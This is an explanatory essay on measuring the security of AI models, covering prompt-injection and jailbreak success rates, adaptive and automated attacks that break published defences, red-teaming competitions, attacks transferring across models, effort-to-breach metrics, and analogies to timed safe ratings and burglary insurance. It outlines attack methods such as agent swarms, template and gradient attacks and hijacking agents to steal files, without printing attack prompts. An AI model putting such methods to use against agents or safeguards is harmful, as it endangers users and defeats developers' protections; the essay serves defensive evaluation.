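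Even under identical conditions, a judge can distort the measurement by making different mistakes on different systems. In another of their examples, two systems that both truly fail half the time get measured failure rates of 46% and 60%, although the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers.

Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures do not rank the twelve defences. They used different test sets and attacks for different defences, so a defence that let through 71% is not necessarily better than one that let through 95%. They also gave the attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken rather than how much computing power that would take.

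The attacker's knowledge changed the result too. MELON, a defence that runs the agent twice and compares its actions, let through 76% of attacks on Llama 3.3 when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of how it worked.

The human competition shows how much success rates depend on who takes part. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. But this compares up to several hundred people with one run of a program. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Success per attempt is even harder to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 28.8% without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. Spotlighting may have made the model easier to attack, but it seems at least as likely that the two challenges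 attracted different people, or that some participants had learned from one before trying the other.

Nasr and colleagues' experiment excluded defences in which an agent lists all its actions before reading any untrusted material, because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. A planted instruction cannot add an action to the list, so attacks that try to do this have a success rate of zero, whoever the attacker is. But these agents cannot handle the many useful tasks that require deciding what to do after reading something.

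### Better attacks and more attempts

The search both rewrote its texts and made many attempts, so its results do not show how much each contributed. Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) come closer to separating the two effects. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes tests of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks.

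CAISI's staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks using a random part of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace. They then tried the attacks on tasks they had held back, so they could not have tuned the attacks to those tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases and the strongest new one in 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments: travel, banking and the messaging program Slack.

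CAISI measured the effect of repetition separately. Its staff tested attacks with five malicious goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Trying each attack 25 times raised average success from 57% to 80%. As with repeated sampling, the gain was limited because some goals were much harder than others. The 80% is a rough figure because it comes from only five goals. Still, the better attacks raised success by 70 percentage points and repetition raised it by 23, although the starting success rates were different.

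A November 2026 test found the same weakness in defences for web-browsing agents. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 pages with ordinary-looking pop-ups whose buttons led to a malicious download or a page the attacker controlled. They first showed each defended agent the unchanged pages, then let a language model revise the pop-up for up to ten rounds using feedback from the defence. After revision, the attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs on average.

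That average is weak evidence about adaptation, because the unchanged pages already succeeded around 90% of the time without any defence, and most of the defences had hardly lowered that rate. Adaptation had the clearest effect on SnapGuard, which checks screenshots for signs of an injected instruction. Attack success rose from 24.3% to 78.3% for agents that see only screenshots, and from 15.9% to 80.6% for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms on the unchanged pages had come from a check of image complexity, and plain page borders had set off many of them. Much of its apparent protection therefore came from a feature of the layout that an attacker could change.

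Zhang and colleagues also retrained another detector, WARD, on their attack pages, and attack success fell from around 90% to zero. But the retrained detector raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77% for the other, which would make it very annoying to use. The success rates before retraining match those for the unchanged pages, so we can't tell from the zero how the detector would fare if the attacker adapted again.

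### Few successes per attempt, yet every model breached

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a competition in which 8,648 attacks succeeded, roughly 3% of all attempts, and every model failed at least once. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid this from the user in its final answer.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5% per attempt, but that still amounts to about 60 successful attacks in roughly 12,000 attempts. The rate is the relevant figure for a company that receives one planted instruction, written by a randomly chosen participant, while the fact that the model was breached at all matters more to a company whose attackers can keep trying until something works.

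The successes were also concentrated. If participants had spread their attempts evenly over the 37 scored scenarios, each scenario would have received about 324. At a uniform success rate of 0.5% per attempt, they would have expected to break about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Uneven effort may explain some of the shortfall, but the shortfall also fits a pattern in which people find a way into one scenario and keep using it, while nobody breaks some of the others. Eventual success was therefore close to certain for an attacker who would accept any of the 37 goals, but much less so for one who needed a particular goal. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, participants broke all 37 scenarios.

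For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. This differs from the flattening curve for repeated sampling because participants could return to a scenario they had already broken, whereas ASR@N counts each goal once.

The rates should not be read as risks in ordinary business, because participants could see the conversation before planting their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages a real attacker often would not have. A few skilled people produced a large share of the successes, so a competition with fewer beginners might well have produced higher rates for the same models. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the rates, because most models faced between 130 and 160 participants and the researchers found no clear link between a model's success rate and the number of people who attacked it.

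### One attack against many models

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, whereas during the competition no more than 8.5% of attempts succeeded against any model. This suggests that success against Opus helps predict success against other models. Some of the difference may come from the scenarios, since those in which Opus failed were probably easier than average. None of the rerun attacks that had broken the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus.

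The same asymmetry appears in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, but CAISI contributed to the analysis, so this is not independent confirmation. Because of the asymmetry, a person who can break the strongest model has a good chance of breaking the weaker ones without further work.

Some attacks also worked on more than one task. One template, with only small changes of wording, produced 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. The researchers found five such families of attacks, and for four of them, a single participant had written every attack.

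This undermines the independence that the formula 1-(1-p)^N assumes. Attempts fail until somebody finds a good template, and then many succeed in quick succession, on several models at once. Suppose 100 companies each have a 1% chance of a breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the average is one a year, and the chance of ten or more in the same year is below one in ten million. If a single discovery would breach all 100, the average is still one a year, but all 100 breaches happen together, on average in one year out of 100. An insurer that could easily survive the first situation could be ruined by the second. The real situation is somewhere between the two, and the transfer results suggest that using different models for different customers gives less protection than it seems to.

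### The same target with different attackers

The most direct way to test whether a failure rate depends on the attacker is to keep the target fixed and change only the attacker. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, did this on a large scale. Their study is an enlarged version of the comparison of attacking and target models mentioned earlier, with more than 600 pairs. They removed the safety training from the attacking models so that none would refuse to help, and measured every model's general capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. For most targets, success depended on the gap in capability as follows:

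logit(ASR) = k·[logit(attacker's score) - logit(target's score)] + b,

where logit(p) is ln(p/(1-p)) and the ASR is the share of harmful requests that the best of four attack methods could break. The middle values across targets were k = 1.73 and b = -0.79. For a target with a score of 60%, the formula gives an ASR of 10% against an attacker that scores 40%, 31% against an equally capable one, and 71% against one that scores 80%.

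The fit has exceptions. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training, and later Llama models lost this advantage. Panfilov and colleagues also note that their formula could fail if someone trained a model specifically to attack.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained by having it play against a varied group of defending models, which were learning at the same time. Wallace and colleagues tested different attackers on scenarios from the prompt-injection competition, always with GPT-5.1 as the target. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without access to the target, it did about as well as the human participants. It did clearly better when it could try out its attacks first, and GPT-Red did best. Less than a year earlier, Nasr and colleagues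 had found people more successful than their automated search. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

In another experiment, the same attacking model had the same number of queries under two arrangements. It succeeded more often when it could revise its attack after each reply than when it made independent attempts, so repetition alone doesn't explain the higher success rate. The advantage grew with the number of queries.

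OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate per attempt against that model fell below 4%. This is a large improvement on earlier OpenAI models, although GPT-5.6's training gave it more preparation for GPT-Red than for any other attacker.

The clearest experiment comes from Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). Groups of 16 cooperating agents attacked 100 scenarios, and the agents in a group shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. The agents' goals were harmless but unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading when the user wanted to book a tutor. The table gives ASR@150, the share of scenarios broken within 150 attempts, for attackers running on four different models.

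| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |

Each row describes one unchanged target. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the ASR was 21% against the oldest attacker and 69% against the strongest. The ASR also varied widely between targets. Argon succeeded against Kimi K3 in 95% of scenarios but against a copy of itself in only 13%. The small differences among the three Flash attackers mean little, since the paper reports one of these pairings twice, once as 89% and once as 83%.

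The Gemini 4 Argon row is the most worrying for a certifier. Three different attackers each failed in all 100 scenarios. Any one of those results would put the true rate of successful attacks below about 3% with 95% confidence, yet the next attacker reached 13%. With the full budget of 320 attempts, the figure rose to 34%. The 3% limit accounts only for chance in the choice of scenarios, so it doesn't cover attackers that nobody has tried yet.

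Failure rates also depended on the attacker's experience and information. Argon broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65% of scenarios within 150 attempts when it had no examples of earlier successes, and in 95% when it could save each successful attack and use it on later scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash never broke Argon when Argon's reasoning was hidden, but succeeded in 8% of scenarios when it could read that reasoning.

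Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's safety filters and other defences outside the model, so the complete products should be harder to attack. A model may also be more likely to follow a planted instruction when the action looks harmless. Even so, a certificate based only on old attacks would make a model look far more secure than it is. Attacks from the human competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models, although this figure is not directly comparable with Argon's 34% because the scenarios are different.

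With its full budget, the strongest attacker broke 99% of the scenarios on four of the seven targets, so the test could no longer distinguish between those four. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) describes the same problem with jailbreaks, where two models can both show 100% attack success even though one takes ten times as much effort to break.

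## Measuring security by the attacker's effort

Engineers measure reliability as the probability that a machine runs for a given time without failing. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues wanted a similar measure for security. Official ratings then, such as the US Department of Defense's Orange Book levels, graded the safeguards in a design. A higher grade gave grounds for trust, but it didn't measure how well a system would withstand attacks.

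### Effort in place of time

Most reliability terms have a counterpart in security. A fault becomes a vulnerability, a failure becomes a breach, and the conditions of use include attackers as well as ordinary users. But operating time doesn't carry over as a measure. A machine with a design fault will fail sooner or later if people keep using it, while a system with a serious vulnerability can run forever without a breach if nobody attacks it. Ten years without a breach may therefore mean that the system is strong, or only that nobody attacked it.

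Littlewood and colleagues therefore replaced time with the attacker's effort. Effort includes money, hours, experience and ability, as well as work done away from the target, such as practising on a different system. It also covers attacks where time doesn't matter, such as bribery, where the chance of success depends on the size of the bribe.

Let E be the effort an attacker spends before the next breach. E varies from one attack to another, and its probability distribution is the effort-to-breach distribution. The security function

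R(e) = P(E > e)

is the chance that the system is still unbroken after effort e. The hazard rate, h(e) = f(e)/R(e), where f is the probability density of E, measures how likely a breach is with the next small amount of effort, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard is a constant λ, then R(e) = e^(-λe) and the mean effort to a breach is 1/λ. With a mean of 1,000 hours, an attacker who spends 100 hours has a 9.5% chance of success.

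Owners who want to know the chance of a breach in the next year also need to know how much effort attackers will spend in that year. Suppose the mean effort to a breach is 1,000 hours. If attackers spend ten hours a year on the system, the chance of a breach within the year is 1%. If they spend 5,000 hours a year on the same system, the chance is 99.3%.

Littlewood and colleagues treated only the relation between effort and breaches as an attribute of the system, partly because data on how much effort attackers spend over time are hard to get and depend heavily on the application. They also found it more natural to think of security as the ability to resist a specified effort than as an average over attackers' actual behavior. Separating resistance from attacker behavior suits an insurer, because a laboratory can measure resistance while someone else estimates the number of attackers. But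 resistance is still not a property of the system alone. Littlewood and colleagues pointed out that effort cannot capture every difference between environments, so a mean effort to breach also needs a description of the environment it applies to.

### Does the hazard stay constant?

A mean describes the whole distribution only if the hazard is constant, but we can expect it to both fall and rise. Attackers probably try their most promising ideas first, so the hazard falls as they run out of good ones. It also rises as they learn from their failures. For example, an attacker who works through n possible passwords without repeating any has a 1/n chance of success on the first try and a 1/(n-m) chance after m failures. He could also sell the list of wrong passwords to someone else, who would then need fewer tries.

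Littlewood and colleagues thought the two tendencies might roughly cancel out, but left the question to experiment. They also allowed that R(e) might never fall to zero, so that even unlimited effort might not produce a breach.

If several attackers are alike and independent, and the hazard is constant, only their total effort matters, so 1,000 people who try for an hour each are as dangerous as one person who tries for 1,000 hours. Littlewood and colleagues called this assumption naive. The prompt-injection competition is another reason to doubt it, because a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes.

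To settle such questions, they proposed having "tame" attackers attack a chosen system, recording what happened and interviewing the attackers. Some of these researchers later did this with researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. *On measurement of operational security* (Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, 1994) describes a pilot experiment that tested whether anyone could collect such data. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) describes two experiments on the problems of measuring effort and reward.

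*A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective*, a 1996 Chalmers doctoral thesis, describes the design and main result of two such experiments. Researchers monitored a group of people who had permission to attack a given system under controlled conditions. Effort was the difficult variable because it had to combine the attackers' education, skill and experience with their resources, hours worked, hours online and computer time. The attacks fell into three phases, with most in the "standard attack phase". According to a statistical test, it was "not improbable" that an exponential distribution, which has a constant hazard, could describe the attackers' behaviour in that phase.

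This is encouraging but fairly weak support, since data consistent with one distribution may also fit several others. The result also covers only the phase when practised attackers are in the middle of their work. The mean effort in that phase may not apply to beginners, or to people who have already tried everything they know.

### A lone attacker and a well-funded tester

Counting effort in hours also shows how unequal attack and defence can be. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) gives the example of Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to steal a list of informers from a British Army computer. Brian's job is to find the bugs in the computer's software before Paddy does. The software is a large program like Windows 2000, with a million bugs, and a tester takes a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy has a day job and can test for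 only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

With a million bugs in the software, a tester finds one about every 1,000 hours, so in the first year Paddy finds one and Brian finds about 10,000. The chance that Paddy's bug is among Brian's is 1-e^(-0.01), or about 1%. Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but Brian would need 100 million hours of testing to find that many. The corrected figures support Anderson's argument more strongly.

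Anderson adds that after ten years Brian will have found Paddy's bug. But at 10 million hours of testing a year, his chance of having found it by then is only about 10%. Even at 100 million hours a year, it would be only 63%, because random testing can keep missing the same bug. In those ten years, Paddy will have found about nine more.

We can also express the example as effort to breach. If Brian tests for T hours and fixes everything he finds, Paddy's average effort to find a bug rises from 1,000 hours to 1,000·e^(T/10^9) hours. Brian's first 10 million hours of testing therefore add about ten hours to Paddy's effort. Brian would need to test for 693 million hours to double it.

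Anderson considers several factors that could reduce Paddy's advantage over Brian. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs about 100 helpers, but that is still far less effort than Brian's. A single repair might also remove a whole class of bugs. For example, a new compiler that eliminated half of the security-critical bugs would double Paddy's effort. Designers could also make the security-critical part of the program small enough for testers to find all its bugs, but Anderson expects commercial pressure to prevent this.

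The example assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find and that testers come across them at random. Littlewood and colleagues expected different attackers to partly agree on which attacks look promising. If Brian shares Paddy's hunches, he is more likely to have fixed the bugs that Paddy would have found, so real defenders probably do somewhat better than the example suggests.

### Hours to a jailbreak

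AISI applies the idea to AI models by timing how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak, much as laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they resist attack. A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests and gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The experts have found one for every system they have tested.

The 40-fold difference in resistance to biological misuse mentioned earlier is a difference in the expert time needed to attack two models. Attacking the first took 10 minutes, and attacking the second, released six months later, took over 7 hours. The experts only had to find and apply an existing public attack for the first model, but they had to develop a new one for the second. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

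AISI describes the measure as the time an expert red-teamer needs, but does not give the number of testers, which matters because individual times vary widely. Suppose one expert attacked each model once and the times followed an exponential distribution. The times for two equally resistant models would then differ by a factor of 40 or more in about 5% of comparisons. The second model is very probably harder to break, since several companies had added new layers of safeguards in the meantime, but 40 is only a rough estimate of how much harder.

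In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, called time to attack "a pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones. His figures show that a single time is a poor summary of a model's security. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Davies attributes most of the improvement in security to developers' investment in safeguards rather than to smarter models.

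Results from 2026 are in the same range. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. AISI published dozens of other studies up to October 2026, but apparently none made another comparison like the one that produced the 40-fold difference.

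An expert's hour is also becoming a less stable unit of effort, because it leaves out the work done by algorithms. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) describes a test of another model in which AISI's team used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts until the model complied.

FAR.AI measures the attacker's effort in dollars instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* defines a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, the weakest of the four models, FAR.AI estimates that an attacker with its toolkit would spend $58 to find a universal jailbreak that worked in every field tested, and $24 to find one for cyberattacks alone.

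These prices depend on how the attacker works. The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calculates one price for an attacker who screens each candidate with a few queries before testing it fully, and another for an attacker who fully tests every candidate. Suppose that one candidate in 100 works, that a full test takes 100 queries, and that five queries are enough to rule out a failure. The attacker who screens needs about 600 queries on average to find a candidate that works, while the other needs about 10,000. FAR.AI also warns that its headline figures assume an attacker with little skill. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

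Developers have started to report resistance in a similar way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the model's resistance to jailbreaks as a function of the attacker's budget, where the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. For prompt injections in material the model reads, the card reports the average share of queries on which the model resisted, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker would need 27 attempts on average at the lower figure and 476 at the higher one. Both figures are for attacks by GPT-Red, and an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training might need fewer attempts.

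### Risk plotted against computing power

Attempts can differ enormously in how much computing they use. In *Risk Under Pressure*, published in June 2026, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues propose measuring an attack by its computing, as cryptographers do when they estimate the work needed to break a cipher. They count floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. One pass through a model takes about 2NL FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters in the model and L is the length of the text in tokens (words or parts of words). They add up the FLOPs used by the target, the attack and the judge, then plot the share of requests on which the attack succeeds against the average FLOPs per request. This risk-compute curve shows, for example, how much computing it takes to succeed on half of the requests.

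They tried this on small open models with up to ten attempts per request. A template attack puts the request into one of eight standard prompts that disguise it. A gradient attack uses the model's internal calculations to search for added text that makes the model comply. The table gives the computing needed to make the model comply with half of the requests, in trillions of FLOPs, and the share of requests for which the template attack succeeded within ten attempts.

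| Model | Gradient attack | Template attack | Broken by templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 8 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 400 | 23 | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | never reached half | 21 | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189 | 25 | 83% |
| Tulu 3, after early training in following instructions | never reached half | 52 | 50% |
| Tulu 3, after all its training | 504 | 26 | 90% |

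The larger Qwen2.5 model takes 20 times as much computing to break as the small one if the attacker uses gradients, but less than three times as much with templates. An attacker who can choose will use templates, so most of the 20-fold increase adds no protection. Which of the two Qwen3 models is harder to break depends on the attack. Extra safety training slightly increased the computing needed for the template attack, but the gradient attack broke half of the requests on the safety-trained model, which it never did on the original.

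The effort an attacker needs also differs by about a factor of five between kinds of harm on the safety-trained Qwen3 model, with harassment requiring the most and cybercrime the least. An average over all requests would hide this difference from an insurer worried mainly about hacking.

All these attacks take little effort in absolute terms. A run of the gradient attack on 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics card, or about one to three minutes per request. None of the attacks adapted to a particular defence, and Ehghaghi and colleagues expect adaptive attacks to give a tighter measure of resistance.

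*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), from October, combines effort and success in one score. A success scores lower the more queries it took, and a failure scores zero. A single number makes models easy to rank, but a middling score can mean either that attacks succeeded immediately on half of the requests or that they succeeded on all of them after many queries. A curve of success rate against number of queries distinguishes the two cases.

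### Skill, publication and cheaper search

Minutes, dollars and FLOPs are hard to compare. *Risk Under Pressure* points out that FLOPs can be converted into energy, computer time or money once we know the hardware or the contract. But skill can't be converted this way, and seven hours of an expert's work is quite different from seven hours of a novice's. It is best to publish several figures, each with a description of the attacker.

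Publishing an attack further complicates measuring security by effort. Littlewood and colleagues noted that some vulnerabilities allow many further breaches with little effort after the first, and they defined E as the effort to the first breach through a particular vulnerability. That definition leaves out everyone who copies the attack. If someone spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and then publishes it, and 100 other people each spend ten minutes applying it, the average effort per attacker is about 14 minutes. Some of the jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test used building blocks from public forums and code repositories, which anyone could find in about fifteen minutes.

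Copied attacks do not always work. When Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared gradient attacks on a very small model and used them on a larger one, the attacks succeeded on only 15% of the requests, and more computation hardly helped. A developer that runs its own model can also fix the weakness once it learns of it, which makes the published attack useless and raises the effort again. Somebody has to tell the developer first, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers lack effective channels for reporting jailbreaks. Its examples include a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models on which FAR.AI's toolkit had found no universal jailbreak. As AISI points out, developers cannot fix models that people have already downloaded, so a published attack permanently lowers the effort needed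 to break those models.

AI also reduces the effort needed for the search itself. People had spent over 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system of filters around its models, and found only one fully successful attack. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced that a fully automated method had broken the classifiers. One success in 3,700 hours may have been a sound estimate for people working by hand, but it did not show how the classifiers would hold up against automated search.

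AI agents can now search ordinary computer networks for weaknesses too. For the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), researchers built a simulated company network that had no planted route for an attacker and whose design had passed a security review. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50, according to The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra raises cyberattack fears after breaking UK security test* (2026). The researchers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same help.

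Easier search helps defenders too, but Anderson's example suggests that it would favour the attacker until both sides could test far more than before. Suppose that Paddy, the attacker, and Brian, the defender, can each test for k times as many hours as before, that Brian goes first, and that he fixes every bug he finds without creating new ones. Paddy then finds about k·e^(-k/100) bugs in a year. He finds one bug at k = 1 and 37 at k = 100, but only 0.05 at k = 1,000, because Brian has already removed nearly all of them.

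Fixing the bugs might well delay Brian before he got that far. Anderson joked that even at the original rate, Microsoft would have stopped reading Brian's reports. It is also unclear whether a model has a limited number of possible jailbreaks that a defender could use up, as the program in this example has a limited number of bugs.

### When a day of computing is enough

Nasr and colleagues, who broke the twelve defences, take the stricter view that a defence is not secure if an attacker can beat it with a day of ordinary computing. By that standard, a model that withstands three minutes of computing is no better than one that withstands one minute. *Risk Under Pressure* takes the opposite view, that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, not impossible. Security specialists have long judged encryption in a similar way, by comparing the cost of reading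 the data with what the data are worth to the attacker.

The stricter view seems right for the most serious kinds of misuse. Someone prepared to spend months on a biological weapon will not give up because a jailbreak takes seven hours. The stricter view is less useful to a buyer or an insurer choosing among systems that would all fail the test. Littlewood and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that most attackers spend little effort, and for them the difference between ten minutes and seven hours is large. If the hazard is constant, an expert who gives up after an hour has a 99.8% chance of breaking a model that takes ten minutes on average, and a 13% chance of breaking one that takes seven hours. An expert who keeps trying for a month will almost certainly break both.

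## Burglary-resistant safes: certificates stated in minutes of attack

For about a century, American manufacturers have sold safes certified to withstand a skilled attack for a set number of minutes. Most of these certificates come from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a testing organisation. UL first tested a safe against burglary in 1923, according to the dealer Safe and Vault Store.

UL also tests safes against fire, and a safe can do very well in one kind of test and very badly in the other. Hunter (1993), in *Filing Cabinets and Safes for Protection of Paper Records, Computer Media*, explains the fire ratings to US National Park Service staff. A safe in the top class for paper records keeps its contents below 350°F for four hours in a fire that reaches 2,000°F, and it must still protect them after a 30-foot fall. But Hunter warns that containers built to resist fire rarely withstand forced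 entry for more than a minute or so. Unlike a fire, which heats the whole container, a burglar can concentrate on one weak spot.

### How UL times an attack

The lowest burglary rating is for residential containers, which many people use to store guns. Until 2016, UL had a single test for them, a five-minute attack with common hand tools. UL Solutions' *Residential Security Container Standard Revised* (2017) describes the three levels that replaced it. At level one, one technician has five minutes with tools such as drills, screwdrivers and hammers. At level two, two technicians have ten minutes and better tools, including carbide drills, and the container fails if they make a six-square-inch opening in the door or front face. Level three also lasts ten minutes, but the tools are more aggressive and a two-square-inch opening is enough to fail the container. A buyer therefore couldn't tell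 from the minutes alone which of the two higher levels is stronger.

The standard for commercial safes is UL's *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011). A TL-15 safe resists tools for 15 minutes and a TL-30 safe for 30. The letters TR add cutting torches, and TX adds explosives as well. UL (2009) listed ten classes. The highest, TXTL-60X6, withstands torches, explosives and tools for an hour. For an ordinary TL-15 or TL-30 rating, testers attack the door and front face. "X6" means the rating covers all six sides.

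The minutes are net working time, counted only while a tool is in contact with the safe. Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* explains that the testers succeed if they open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole right through the door or front face. According to *UL Rated Safes*, an account by the manufacturer American Security Safes, two testers receive the drawings and specifications and have about 20 minutes to plan, and the clock stops when they change tools.

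All of this favours the attacker. JCK's *How Safe Is Your Safe?*, an article for jewellers, estimates that a typical burglar might need three or four times as long as the testers. Matt Blaze writes in *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (2004) that even a US government container rated at zero minutes against force may take an hour or longer to open outside the laboratory.

But Blaze warns against treating a rating as a guaranteed minimum, because a tool or technique the testers didn't know about could make the break-in much faster. He regards the ratings mainly as a way to compare safes. Even so, he thinks these tests define an attacker's abilities and resources much more precisely than people usually do in computer security.

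A rating against force doesn't cover the lock. UL's Group 1 combination locks should withstand at least 20 hours of an expert trying to work out the combination from how the dial behaves. Most commercial safes have Group 2 locks or unrated ones, and Group 2 locks count as secure only against non-experts. Someone with the right training may therefore be able to open a very solid safe without leaving a mark.

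The rating also depends on the laboratory. According to Mike Palmer Consultancy's *How safe*, safes with the same grade under the European burglary standard, EN 1143-1, were not all equally good, though British insurers at first believed they were. The industry set up a body to monitor the test laboratories.

### From steel to premiums

Insurers' older classes describe a safe's construction and involve no timed attack. A B-class safe has a steel door less than an inch thick and a steel body less than half an inch thick, according to American Security Safes' *What Level of Protection Is Right for You?*. Michelbacher and Carr's 1924 paper *Burglary, Theft and Robbery Insurance* gives an early definition of the C class: steel walls, a steel door at least an inch thick, and a combination lock. A buyer can check most of these requirements by measuring the safe. But two doors of the same thickness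 can differ greatly in drill resistance, and Safe and Vault Store's *Burglary Ratings* advises buyers of B-class safes to examine the lock and the drill-resistant plates themselves.

Michelbacher and Carr explain how American insurers turned such classes into premiums. For banks, the rating manual had ten classes of vault and eight of safe, and gave a rate for each of the 80 combinations. The insurer then applied discounts in sequence, each to the amount left after the previous one. In their example, a Chicago bank insures $1 million of securities for a year and keeps them in five safes, each with four inches of steel in its doors, inside two reinforced vaults.

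| Step | Discount | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| $3.70 per $1,000 for this class of safe and vault | none | $3,700.00 |
| Illinois, where burglary was fairly common | 10% | $3,330.00 |
| A large city, with more police | 40% | $1,998.00 |
| Best class of alarm, completely installed | 65% | $699.30 |
| One night watchman who signals every hour | 30% | $489.51 |
| Insurance divided equally among the five safes | 20% | $391.61 |
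| Securities only, no cash | 25% | $293.70 |

Without the alarm and the watchman, the bank would have paid $1,198.80. These two precautions lowered the premium by about three-quarters, although neither made the safes harder to open.

Insurers gave the larger discounts only for protection they could check. A watchman who signalled an outside station at least once an hour earned the bank a 30% discount. One who kept no record of his rounds earned it 10%, because the insurer could not confirm he had been there. PropertyCasualty360's *Burglar Alarm Systems* (2000) explains that the outside station is an independent business with no interest in the protected property. The alarm needed a UL certificate. If a bank promised three watchmen and then dismissed two, the insurer reduced the cover to the amount the same premium would have bought with one watchman.

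In *Coverage and Underwriting Aspects of Burglary Insurance* (1960), Richardson and Wolfrum described the percentage discounts for shops and other businesses as estimates with no recent statistics behind them. As far as they knew, nobody had recently compared the losses of protected and unprotected premises. Insurers had recorded the type of safe in 1948, later stopped, and planned to start again in 1961, so they could hardly have known what an extra 15 minutes of resistance was worth in dollars. The discounts still gave owners a reason to improve their security. Richardson and Wolfrum point out that a burglar-proof chest could pay for itself through a few years' savings on premiums.

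Insurers could correct the general level of their rates even if some of their discounts were wrong. In 1966, Newman's *Burglary Insurance Ratemaking* worked through a recent example from one state. Over five years, insurers had handled 9,417 claims, and losses had risen from 46% of premiums to 70%, so they chose a 20% rate increase. Insurers use the same method for accidents. It worked reasonably well for burglary because the losses came from thousands of separate burglaries, most of them small, and no single burglar's discovery could change the total by much.

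### Minutes until somebody comes

A safe only has to keep burglars out until somebody arrives to stop them, which is why alarms and watchmen earned such large discounts. If guards arrive 12 minutes after an alarm, a safe that resists for 15 minutes is good enough, but one that resists for 10 is not. This assumes that the alarm goes off when the burglars start work. If it goes off only when the door opens, the safe's resistance gives the guards no extra time. The largest alarm discounts therefore required wiring that covered the top, bottom and all sides of the safe or vault, as well as its outer doors.

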